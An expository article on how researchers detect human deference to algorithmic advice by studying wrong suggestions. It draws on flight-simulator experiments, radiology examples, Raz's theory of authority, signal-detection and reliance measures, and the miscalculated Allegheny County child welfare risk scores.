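# Detecting deference by exposing decision makers to erroneous algorithmic advice

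## Why wrong advice reveals what correct advice hides

Hospitals, courts and welfare agencies give many of their staff algorithmic tools, which process the data on a case and return a score or a suggestion. A person still makes the final decision and is expected to notice when the tool is wrong. It is hard to observe whether they would, because a tool good enough to deploy is usually right, and when it is right, someone who has stopped thinking about their cases makes the same decisions as a careful colleague. Researchers have therefore studied what people do when the tool is wrong, either by finding deployed tools that had miscalculated or by inserting wrong suggestions on purpose.

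Suppose a neighbour calls a child welfare hotline to report that two small children are alone in a flat most evenings. The hotline's screening tool searches the county's records and displays a risk score of 17 out of 20. Ana listens to the call, reads the family's file, finds two earlier reports of the same kind and sends an investigator. Ben sends one after only glancing at the score. Their supervisor cannot tell the two apart from their decisions, however many cases like this she reviews. Now suppose a software fault drops the earlier reports from the calculation and the score falls to 4, while the call and the file stay the same. Ana still sends an investigator because she has read the file, but Ben relies on the score and closes the case.

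### Following, weighing and deferring

Following means deciding as the tool suggests, whatever the reason. Ana and Ben both follow the tool when the screen shows 17. Overriding means deciding against the tool's recommendation, as Ana does when the screen shows 4. Weighing means treating the advice as one piece of evidence alongside one's own. A worker weighs the advice if she is undecided after a vague call and a high score persuades her to visit. Deferring means letting the advice replace one's own assessment, so that one's own evidence no longer affects the decision. Ben defers, since nothing in the call or the file could have changed his decision.

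Judgment shows up in the data as error tracking, which means following the tool less often when it is wrong than when it is right. A worker who follows 90% of right suggestions and 60% of wrong ones has an error-tracking score of 30 percentage points, compared with zero for Ben.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when a driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides it into two classes of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the tool raised no flag, as when a radiologist overlooks a visible tumour that the software left unmarked. In a commission error, a person acts because the tool wrongly raised a flag, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of healthy tissue because the software marked it.

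Medical studies usually report such errors through sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader catches, so a radiologist who detects 80 of 100 cancers has a sensitivity of 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader correctly clears, so a radiologist who clears 900 of 1,000 healthy patients has a specificity of 90%. Omission errors lower sensitivity, and commission errors lower specificity.

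People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports that forecasters lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake, and avoid the algorithm even when they have watched it outperform the human. Consider a sales manager who drops a forecasting model after one bad quarter, though her own forecasts were worse. She will override the model's wrong advice too, so anyone who looked only at its mistakes would take her for a good judge.

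### The four combinations of advice and decision

A test for deference therefore needs the person's record on right advice as well as on wrong advice.

| | Person follows | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right | Correct adherence. Judging, weighing and deferring all lead here, so the decision reveals almost nothing. | Detrimental override. The person adds a mistake; many of these point to algorithm aversion or weak judgment. |
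| Tool wrong | Detrimental adherence. Deference always leads here; an independent misjudgment sometimes does. | Corrective override. The person's own evidence affected the decision, unless she overrides right advice just as often. |

The names of the four outcomes come from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), which reports an experiment with 240 people. Participants looked at used-car listings, each with an AI verdict beside it, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the listings so that the verdict was right exactly 75% of the time. Of all decisions, 54.2% were correct adherence, 20.8% detrimental overrides, 15.3% detrimental adherence and 9.7% corrective overrides. Participants therefore followed right verdicts about 72% of the time and wrong verdicts about 61% of the time, a difference of only about 11 points.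 When they overrode the AI, they were about twice as likely to reject a right verdict as a wrong one.

Anyone who had accepted every verdict would have scored 75%. The participants scored between 62% and 67%, depending on how much the display told them about the AI's reasoning. Deference can be the more accurate policy, and accuracy is for that reason a poor guide to whether anyone is judging. The arithmetic is short. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the tool is right, *R* the rate at which a person follows right advice and *W* the rate at which she follows wrong advice. In a yes-or-no task her accuracy is

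*aR* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *W*).

If she agrees with the tool more often, and *R* and *W* both rise by the same amount *d*, her accuracy changes by (2*a* − 1)*d*. With a tool that is right 75% of the time, she gains half a point of accuracy for every extra point of agreement, without getting any better at spotting errors. Mishra's participants did almost exactly this. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% with the barest display to 66.9% with the fullest. They followed right verdicts more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but overrode wrong ones less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

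The overall rate at which people follow advice is no better as a measure. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a tool that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. Her accuracy can range from one third, if she overrides only correct recommendations, to 100%, if she overrides only errors. After three experiments, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends examining responses to correct and incorrect output separately.

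Asking people how much they trust the tool doesn't help much either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust it highly without having assessed its advice. Their review uses terms common across the field. Over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, under-reliance is rejecting correct advice, and appropriate reliance is distinguishing correct from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

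The rate of following wrong advice can overstate deference, because some of the people who agreed with a wrong verdict on a car would have reached the same verdict alone. To separate them out, a researcher needs an unaided baseline, which shows how the same or comparable people decide the same cases without the tool, or each person's own answer from before the advice appeared. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses first answers and defines over-reliance as dropping a correct one for wrong advice. Mishra and colleagues had neither, since every participant saw the verdict together with the listing, so their 61% rate of following is only an upper limit on deference.

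### Two senses of "wrong"

A score can be wrong about the case, as when the tool rates a child as safe and the child comes to harm, or wrong by the tool's own formula, because the software misread the inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish the shown score, which the worker saw, from the assessed score, which the tool should have displayed had it read the inputs correctly. In the hotline example, the shown score is 4 and the assessed score is 17. A score can be wrong in one of these ways without being wrong in the other. For example, a correctly computed 17 may belong to a family in which nothing bad would have happened, and a miscalculated 4 may belong to a child who does stay safe.

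False predictions are hard to use as a test of deference, partly because a single outcome rarely proves a forecast wrong. Even if the tool estimates risk perfectly, harm will occur in one in ten families with a 10% risk. Tools also often fail on cases where the records are thin or misleading. If a worker and the tool both misjudge such a family, she may have deferred to the tool, or she may have been misled by the same records.

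A miscalculated score can reveal deference because it can change the advice without changing the facts of the case. Two families with matching files and similar calls can be shown with scores of 17 and 4, and if workers treat them differently, the score is the likely reason. Workers who blindly follow the displayed score will investigate families shown with a 4 equally often, whatever their assessed scores. If they investigate more often when the assessed score was high, something besides the displayed score influenced their decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues based their analysis on this reasoning.

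Software faults do not occur at random, which weakens this method. For example, a fault that drops criminal records from the calculation lowers the scores only of families who have such records, and those families may differ in other ways that a worker can hear on the phone. Also, a worker who corrects a miscalculated score moves towards the score the formula should have produced, which may itself be wrong about the child.

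The difficulty is smaller in diagnosis, because a biopsy or a panel of experts can usually establish the correct answer. A researcher can show two groups of doctors the same X-ray, giving one group a correct suggestion and the other a suggestion known to be wrong about that case.

### The flight-simulator experiments

The method comes from aviation. By the 1990s, computers in airliner cockpits were calculating routes and diagnosing faults, and the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka set out to learn whether crews still checked them. *Automation Bias*, which they wrote with colleagues, attributed the errors they were looking for to using automated cues as a shortcut instead of watchfully seeking information.

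*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight short simulated flights on a desktop computer, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. A hundred events during the session, such as a gauge entering its red zone, required the student to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka programmed it to stay silent on six of the hundred events and to give a wrong prompt on six others. She told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so the evidence against each wrong prompt was on the screen and they knew they could rely on it.

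Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Students with the aid erred more often when it gave a wrong prompt, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid raised the overall rate of correct responses from about 84% to about 89%, so an airline that counted only correct responses would have seen only the improvement.

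The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed its wrong prompts. Those who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. One limit of the design is that the students without an aid received no prompts, so they provide a baseline for missed events but not for responses to wrong prompts.

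The students in the simulator may have looked at the gauges and given them too little weight, which is poor weighing rather than deference, or they may have deferred by never looking. Skitka approached the question with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined a cockpit in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing, and read how reliable each source was. They mostly chose the more reliable source, with no overall preference for the computer. Skitka inferred that the students in the simulator had failed to check the gauges. The inference is plausible but indirect, because a written scenario puts the gauge reading in front of participants, so checking it takes no effort.

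Getting people to check proved difficult. In another simulator experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, errors did not fall when students had a second crew member, were told to verify every prompt, or saw the word "Verify" on the display. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand cut the number of wrong prompts they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

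Trained pilots also deferred to false warnings. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of the pilots shut the engine down, and afterwards stated on a questionnaire that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

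### Accidental and planted errors

Skitka's silent aid and false prompts were planted errors, wrong suggestions that researchers insert on purpose. Researchers have since used the technique with radiologists reading mammograms and with people using chatbots. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had participants answer 30 questions and rate their confidence, then discuss some of the questions with an AI assistant assigned to argue for a true or a false answer. Planting errors lets researchers choose which cases contain an error and how large it is, and collecting answers before the advice provides the comparison that the used-car experiment lacked.

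An agency could not ethically show its staff scores about real children that it knew were false, so what is known about such decisions comes from accidents, like the fault that miscalculated child welfare scores in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers can't control which cases an accidental error affects, but they can study professionals making decisions with real consequences. Laboratory studies often lack both the professionals and the consequences. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, who have little expertise with which to judge the advice.

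## What following a wrong suggestion does and does not prove

Suppose that software deliberately set up to give a wrong answer clears a mammogram that contains a cancer, and a radiologist follows it and sends the patient home. An unaided baseline can show how likely she was to miss that cancer on her own. If she would probably have caught it, the software changed her decision, but it could have done so in at least four ways, and some reflect worse on her than others.

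### Four reasons for following an error

A radiologist who follows a wrong suggestion may still have weighed it. She may have seen a suspicious shadow, known that the software is usually right, and concluded that the shadow was probably harmless. A mistaken colleague would have misled her in the same way.

She may have deferred. She saw the shadow, but it made no difference, because she had already settled on going with the software.

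Or she may have read the verdict and scrolled through the images without really looking. That is also deference, since evidence she never gathered cannot affect her decision, but it has a different remedy. Skitka inferred that her students in the flight simulator had failed to check. People who fail to check need a reason to look at the evidence more than they need training in how to weigh it.

The last possibility is that she was protecting herself. She still thinks the patient probably has cancer, but she expects that missing a cancer the software also missed will be easier to explain than ordering a needless biopsy against its advice. Her decisions look like deference even though what she saw still affects her beliefs.

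One followed error fits all four accounts. They differ in what should happen when a researcher changes something else.

| Explanation | Her own evidence gets stronger | She learns that the tool is less reliable | She privately states a probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing | She follows less often | She follows less often | It reflects both the verdict and the image |
| Deference | No change | She may stop deferring, or carry on as before | It reflects the verdict, whatever the image shows |
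| Not looking | No change, unless something makes her look | She may start looking | It reflects the verdict, and she can say little about the image |
| Self-protection | Little change while following remains the safer choice | Little change, unless the blame shifts as well | It can contradict her decision |

Varying the strength of staff's own evidence separates those who weigh a tool's advice against that evidence from those who defer to the tool. Telling staff that the tool has become less reliable does not separate them, because a sensible person may defer to a good tool and stop when it gets worse.

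### How a perfect weigher misses a cancer

Clara, a radiologist, examines a mammogram and puts the probability of cancer at 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Her software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its errors are independent of hers, so it is no more likely to fail on images she finds hard than on others. The software returns "no cancer".

The software returns that verdict for 10% of patients with cancer and 90% of patients without, so the verdict is nine times as common among the healthy. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, tells Clara to multiply her odds by the ratio of those two rates:

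3 × (0.10 / 0.90) = 1/3.

Clara now puts the odds of cancer at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. If she recalls patients for further tests only when the probability exceeds 50%, she sends this one home. If the patient turns out to have cancer, Clara has followed a wrong suggestion without reasoning badly. The same decision would be right for about 75 of 100 such patients.

Now suppose that the image is more alarming and Clara's own odds are 20 to 1. The same verdict lowers them to 20 to 9, about 69%, and she recalls the patient. Her colleague Dev, who defers, sends both patients home. Clara would also keep her first answer if the software were weaker. If it caught only 60% of cancers, it would return "no cancer" for 40% of patients who have one, and her original odds of 3 to 1 would fall only to 4 to 3, about 57%.

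The sign of deference is therefore insensitivity to one's own evidence, and following a single error does not establish it. Clara gives way to the better tool whenever her own probability of cancer is below 90%, so if no image in an experiment takes her above that level, her decisions will not distinguish her from Dev. Asking both for a probability would reveal the difference even then. Clara's probability falls from 75% to 25% on one image and from 60% to 14% on another, whereas Dev gives the same figure for both.

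The 50% cut-off keeps the arithmetic simple, but it strongly affects the conclusion. A radiologist who recalls anyone with at least a 10% chance of cancer would still recall the patient at 25%. She would accept "no cancer" only if her own estimate before the advice had been below 50%. A lower cut-off therefore makes it harder to explain a missed cancer as sound weighing of the evidence. Experiments with chest X-rays have also found that radiologists depart from Bayes' rule.

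### When deference is legitimate

Evidence that Dev defers does not prove that he should stop. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that deference is the point of having authorities. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator expect her to consider the reasons on both sides. Once she has decided, they are supposed to act on her decision instead of reopening the argument. In Raz's view, an authority's directive replaces the reasons it rests on, so someone who adds it to those reasons counts them twice. A hotline worker does this if she sees a risk score that already reflects two earlier reports and then raises her estimate because of those reports.

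Raz held that, in the normal case, an authority is legitimate for a person if she will act better on the reasons that apply to her by following it than by trying to judge them herself. He used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason to set aside certain other reasons. As the legal philosopher Michael Moore explains in *Requiem for a Concept*, Raz meant this idea to cover expert advice as well as commands. If software can count as an expert, the idea applies to Dev.

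Raz's argument for complete replacement concerns error rates. Suppose that I am wrong more often than the authority, and that I make up my own mind before giving its view some extra weight. My error rate falls to the authority's in cases where the extra weight changes my mind, but stays as high as before where I still disagree. Raz concluded that I do best by letting the authority's judgment replace mine every time.

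Raz distinguished an authority's great mistakes from its clear ones. His example is a long addition of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, though the error may be tiny. Another total may be off by thousands, and nobody will find out without redoing the sum. Checking for great mistakes means repeating the authority's work, which removes the benefit of having an authority, but people can check for clear mistakes without repeating that work. Raz took no position on whether clear mistakes release people from an authority's directives, and argued only that his account could accommodate such a limit.

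What a test with wrong advice shows depends on whether people could notice the error without redoing the software's work. Suppose the software misses a faint tumour that only a careful second reading would reveal. A doctor who has good grounds for thinking the software is better than her at this task defers legitimately if she follows it. But if the software describes the left breast when the image is of the right, she could notice the error without repeating the software's work. Researchers who plant only hidden errors will therefore learn mainly whether people redo the tool's work. Sometimes they need to know that. For example, a hospital that employs a second reader is paying for an independent reading, and she doesn't provide one if she defers, however good the software is.

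### Objections to replacement

The strongest objection concerns how people recognise a clear mistake. Noam Gur (2018), in *Legal Directives and Practical Reasons*, starts from the point that even a competent lawmaker sometimes directs people to do wrong, and that even a good rule can give the wrong result in unusual circumstances. Some of these wrongs are so grave and obvious that a moral person must refuse to take part, but nobody can list them all in advance. Raz's defenders can reply that an authority has no power in such cases, but then people have to work out whether they are in one by weighing the reasons for and against obeying, which they were meant to have set aside.

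The addition example avoids this problem because the stray decimal makes the error obvious without any weighing of evidence. Many errors in casework are not obvious in that way. When Ana's screen shows a 4 for the two children left alone, she can see that the score is absurd only because she is still considering the call and the earlier reports and has not let the score replace them.

Gur recommends an attitude between replacement and weighing, a settled disposition to comply that sufficiently strong reasons can overcome. He argues that part of the value of law is that it steers people past common biases, such as overrating themselves, favouring their own interests and preferring benefits that come soon. Someone who weighs every directive afresh lets those biases back in. Similarly, a radiologist who overrates her own eye will override good advice.

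A parallel dispute concerns belief. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's idea to experts, holding that the fact that an authority believes something replaces a person's other reasons for believing it. Her critics often raise the case of a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. Zagzebski answers that the patient can be more certain that the dose is wrong than that the doctor is reliable, and may stop treating the doctor as an authority. The critics reply that the patient reaches this conclusion by using her own knowledge of pills, which the doctor's word was supposed to replace.

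Katherine Dormandy disputes the claim about accuracy. She argues that a person who properly combines an authority's word with her own reasons can form true beliefs at least as reliably as one who sets her own reasons aside, and in some respects more reliably. Clara's case shows how this can happen.

Suppose Clara reads 2,000 mammograms, half of them from patients with cancer (a far higher share than in real screening). Of the 1,000 cancers, 400 look strongly like cancer to her, 435 look moderately like it, 145 look moderately healthy and 20 look strongly healthy. The 1,000 healthy patients follow the same pattern in reverse. A strong impression of cancer therefore means odds of 20 to 1 that the patient has it, and a moderate one means odds of 3 to 1, as before. Clara alone would judge 83.5% of patients correctly and the software judges 90% correctly, so it meets Raz's condition for authority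 over her. If she always followed it, she would also be right 90% of the time. If she instead weighs its verdict against her own impression, she contradicts it only when a strong impression conflicts with the verdict. This happens in 116 cases, and she is right in 80 of them, which raises her accuracy to 92.2%.

Raz's argument assumed that where Clara still disagrees with the authority, her error rate remains higher than the authority's. That assumption fails here because Clara disagrees only in the cases she reads best. A defender of Raz can answer that her strong impressions are right 95% of the time, so the software never had authority over her on those images. That seems fair, but it means she has to examine every image to find out whether she may defer.

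### Measuring more than agreement

The simplest measure is error tracking, which Clara's 2,000 mammograms illustrate. Eva, in the table below, reads images exactly as well as Clara but keeps the software switched off, so her readings match its advice only by coincidence.

| Reader | Follows right verdicts | Follows wrong verdicts | Error tracking | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara, who weighs | 98% | 60% | 38 points | 92.2% |
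| Dev, who defers | 100% | 100% | 0 points | 90% |
| Eva, who reads alone | 83.5% | 16.5% | 67 points | 83.5% |

Positive error tracking shows that something other than the advice influenced the decision, but not that anyone caught a mistake. Eva has the highest error tracking of the three, yet she cannot have noticed any errors because she never saw a verdict. Clara did not notice any either. She applied one rule to every image, and it led her to override wrong verdicts more often than correct ones because cancers look like cancer to her more often than healthy tissue does. Similarly, if families whose scores a fault has lowered also prompt alarming calls, a child welfare worker who responds to such calls will investigate many of those families, even if she never suspects that the scores are wrong.

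Error tracking also mixes up how well people tell right advice from wrong with how ready they are to override anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human overseers, treating an inaccurate or unfair output as the signal they must detect. An override of wrong advice is a hit, and an override of right advice is a false alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which concerns tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, gives the formulas. With hit rate *H* and false-alarm rate *F*,

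*d′* = Φ⁻¹(*H*) − Φ⁻¹(*F*) and *c* = −½[Φ⁻¹(*H*) + Φ⁻¹(*F*)].

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The first quantity, *d′*, measures the person's ability to tell wrong advice from right (called "sensitivity", though not in the medical sense). The second, *c*, is the criterion, which rises as the person becomes more reluctant to override the advice. Clara has a *d′* of about 1.8 and Eva about 1.9, so their measured abilities are almost equal, as they should be. Clara is much more reluctant to override, with a criterion of 1.15 compared with Eva's zero.

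Applying the same formulas to the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues gives a *d′* of 0.31 for participants who saw the least about the AI's reasoning and 0.38 for those who saw the most. The criterion rose from 0.31 to 0.56. The fuller display mostly made people more reluctant to disagree with the AI and did little to help them recognise a wrong verdict.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the false ones and scoring false alarms as well as hits, so that the test does not reward mere suspicion. Small counts can produce a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, which makes *d′* impossible to calculate. The usual correction adds half a case to each count of overrides and one to each total, but it can mislead when errors are rare. Dev overrides none of 200 wrong verdicts and none of 1,800 right ones, yet his corrected *d′*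 is about 0.64, only because the two totals differ.

Researchers can also treat the condition itself as the signal and ask how much evidence a person needs before deciding that it is present. An analyst who learns that the software has found a "match" may accept weaker evidence of one than she otherwise would. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two groups can perform equally well overall even when a recommendation shifts one group's evidence threshold and so changes the errors its members make. It finds that hypothesis-driven systems, which present evidence bearing on possible answers instead of recommending one, leave the threshold close to where it is when people decide unaided.

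A shifted threshold is a sign of deference only if the shift is larger than the tool's record justifies. Clara's threshold shifts too. She demands odds of cancer above 9 to 1 before she contradicts a verdict of "no cancer", but after a verdict of "cancer" she will recall a patient whose odds she had put at only 1 to 8. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) models the person and the tool as detectors with separate sensitivities. A researcher who can estimate both sensitivities can calculate how far the threshold should move.

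### Separating reliance from discrimination

Under the usual definition of appropriate reliance, Clara was wrong to follow the verdict on the 3-to-1 patient, although she had no way of knowing it was false. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the definition confuses forming a sound belief about how often the tool is right with then deciding whether to follow it on a particular case. The definition also treats all errors alike, whether the tool and the person were about equally likely to be right or one was clearly more likely to be.

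They define the reliance level as the probability that a person adopts the tool's answer when it differs from the one she would have given alone. They then compare her results with those of an ideal decision maker who sees both answers and the case, and who chooses the better answer as often as the information allows. Let *R* be the ideal decision maker's expected score, *R₀* the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, and *B* the person's actual score. The framework adds *Rᵐ*, the best score anyone could achieve at the person's own reliance level. Her shortfall then divides into

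reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / (*R* − *R₀*) and discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R₀*).

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Clara's unaided impression conflicts with the software's verdict on 464 of the 2,000 mammograms, and she adopts the verdict on 348 of those, a reliance level of 75%. Since she weighs the evidence perfectly, that is also the appropriate level. Suppose her colleague Frank also adopts the verdict in 75% of conflicts but chooses which ones at random. He gets about 1,768 patients right, compared with 1,844 for Clara and 1,800 for Dev. Frank has no reliance loss but a large discrimination loss. Dev has a large reliance loss but no discrimination loss, because someone who follows every verdict never has to choose which ones to follow. A low discrimination loss is therefore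 evidence of judgment only if the person sometimes overrides the software.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations improved their answers when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, and the experimenters suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants relied on the AI somewhat more than they should have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so telling participants to trust the AI less would not have solved the larger problem.

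In a second experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even an ideal decision maker gained little from consulting them as well. Someone who always deferred to the AI would have outscored the participants in nearly every condition. Such an experiment can show that people follow errors, but it gives participants hardly any chance to show that their own judgment is worth using.

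In the third study, Fogliato and colleagues asked people for both the probability that a defendant would be re-arrested and a yes-or-no prediction. Participants did better on the probabilities, and no fixed rule connected the two answers. This supports asking for probabilities, since a yes-or-no decision can hide how much a person's own evidence influenced her.

The method requires each person's own answer from before the advice appeared and an estimate of what an ideal decision maker could have known. That estimate is hard to make when every case is unique. Guo and colleagues mainly used one that overstates how well an ideal decision maker could do, then confirmed their conclusions with a more conservative one that groups similar cases.

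All of these measures also require someone to establish which advice was wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) shows how hard that can be under the European Union's AI law, under which human overseers are meant to protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccuracies. Its example is software that selects candidates for job interviews. The supplier may define fairness as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, while the employer's overseer defines it differently. If she accepts a shortlist that meets the supplier's standard but not her own, whether she followed an error depends on whose standard applies.

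## Child welfare scores that were miscalculated in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. In August 2016 it gave the hotline's staff a statistical tool that scores each family's risk, but a fault made many of the scores wrong for the next two and a half years. The staff were handling real cases and did not know about the fault, so their decisions show what professionals did with bad advice in their ordinary work.

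### The hotline decision

A screener takes the call and looks up everyone involved in a county database that links records from 21 sources, including child welfare files, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. She enters the details, generates the risk score, and recommends that the county investigate the family ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Her supervisor then decides, so two people usually make the decisions that researchers attribute to hotline workers. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes. The law requires the county to investigate some reports, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse. Staff have discretion over the rest, which mostly concern neglect and other problems short of abuse.

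The score comes from two models. One estimates the probability that a judge will place the child outside the home within two years if the county investigates. The other estimates the probability that someone will report the child again within two years if the county doesn't investigate. The software converts each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score across both models and all children in the referral. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes a referral with two children. The older scores 12 for placement and 15 for a repeat report, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so the screener sees a 15.

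If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the screen also displays a flag that reads "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to screen the call out. A family can have a score of 20 without a flag if the 20 came from the model for repeat reports. Despite the flag's name, the county investigated only 61% of flagged referrals over the life of the tool's first version, compared with 31% of those with low scores. Investigators who visit the families never see the score, so their findings provide a partly independent check on the screeners' decisions.

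### How the fault arose

The tool queried the county's databases while the call was still being processed. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that some of these queries wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with three earlier reports might be scored as having none. Allegheny County Department of Human Services traced part of the problem to code that looked for data in the tables where they would eventually be stored, while during a call they were still in temporary tables. Each of about a thousand variables had its own script, and the system saved too few intermediate results for anyone to retrace a calculation quickly. Just before the launch, researchers had checked that the county's computers reproduced the researchers' scores for past cases. Those cases had complete records, so the check was unlikely to reveal a fault that arose only during a live call.

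The assessed scores are those recalculated with corrected inputs after the fault was discovered. Of 10,946 referrals between the launch and the end of 2017, the shown score was too low in 53%, too high in 24% and correct in 22%. Most differences were small, but a small difference can decide whether a family gets a flag. Of the 2,849 referrals that qualified for a flag, 1,958 were shown without one. Only 41 referrals had a flag they should not have had. The fault therefore created many opportunities for omission errors and very few for commission errors.

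Some scores also changed because the recalculation used information that staff learned later about the adults in a case. For example, the alleged perpetrator may turn out not to be the person staff first recorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that these updates had little effect on the scores, but the updates complicate one of the main results below.

### The first study

The 2020 study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used data from January 2015 to December 2017. It excluded reports that the county had to investigate, families already under investigation and families without a score. This left 27,575 records from 11,802 referrals, with one record for each child.

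The researchers first had to establish that the staff used the tool, since people who ignore advice cannot be misled by it. The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow, but after the launch it chose different ones. Among cases that qualified for a flag, or would have qualified if the tool had existed, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%, with a sharp increase in the month of the launch.

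The county investigated 66% of the records with a flag on the screen, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. By this measure, error tracking was about nine percentage points.

Among cases with a shown score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was an underestimate and about 30% of the others. Families who qualified for a flag had about the same chance of an investigation whatever the screen displayed, even when the shown placement score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high made much less difference. Staff were less likely to investigate overestimated cases than others with the same shown score, but only in the highest score range.

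The investigators' findings supported these decisions. When staff investigated a case whose displayed score of 11 to 15 was too low, the county offered the family services more than half the time, compared with 15% for other cases in that range. De-Arteaga and colleagues concluded that workers did not follow the score blindly and used other information to compensate for the miscalculation.

### What the reanalysis changed

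Percentages like these compare families who may differ in many ways besides the error in their scores. In 2022 the same authors returned to the data with a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. It covered 23,626 referrals, 12,680 from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. In slightly simplified form, the model is

log-odds of investigation = β₀ + β₁*S* + β₂*M* + *D*(β₃ + β₄*S* + β₅*M* + β₆*Over* + β₇*Under* + β₈*Wrong flag* + β₉*Missing flag*) + controls.

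*S* is the assessed score, *M* is 1 if the family qualified for a flag, and *D* is 1 if the call came after the launch. The four named terms are 1 if the fault had that effect and 0 otherwise. The controls cover the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Raising *e* to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. For example, a ratio of 1.7 means that if staff would investigate half of one group, they would investigate 63% of the other.

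Before the launch, each additional point of assessed score was associated with about 7% higher odds of investigation (a coefficient of 0.064). Screeners couldn't see the scores, but they were responding to the call and the records, which partly reflect the same risks. Families in the flag range were somewhat less likely to be investigated than their scores alone would suggest, with an odds ratio of 0.81 (−0.216). After the launch, the effect of each point hardly changed (−0.002), but the odds fell by 46% for families who did not qualify for a flag (−0.620). For families who did qualify, the odds were also multiplied by 3.2 (1.170), which left them about 1.7 times as high as before. The tool mainly redirected investigations towards the families it rated most at risk.

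The remaining terms concern the fault. Each ratio below compares affected families with families who had the same assessed score but whose score was displayed correctly. An asterisk marks estimates that were not statistically significant at the study's 1% threshold.

| Effect of the fault | Odds of an investigation | Odds that an investigation led to services or a reopened case |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | 1.19 | 1.23* |
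| Score too low | 1.70 | 2.76 |
| Flag shown by mistake | 2.06* | 0.24* |
| Flag missing by mistake | 0.80 | 1.13* |

When a family belongs to more than one row, its ratios multiply. Most families with a missing flag also had a score that was too low, so their ratio is 1.70 × 0.80 = 1.36. Staff were more likely to investigate these families than families whose flags appeared correctly.

The 1.70 is surprisingly high. A screener who deferred to the displayed score would investigate families with understated scores less often than families with the same assessed score and a correct display. One who ignored the displayed score, or fully corrected for the error, should investigate both groups equally often. The staff investigated families with understated scores more often, as if these families were at greater risk than even their corrected scores suggested.

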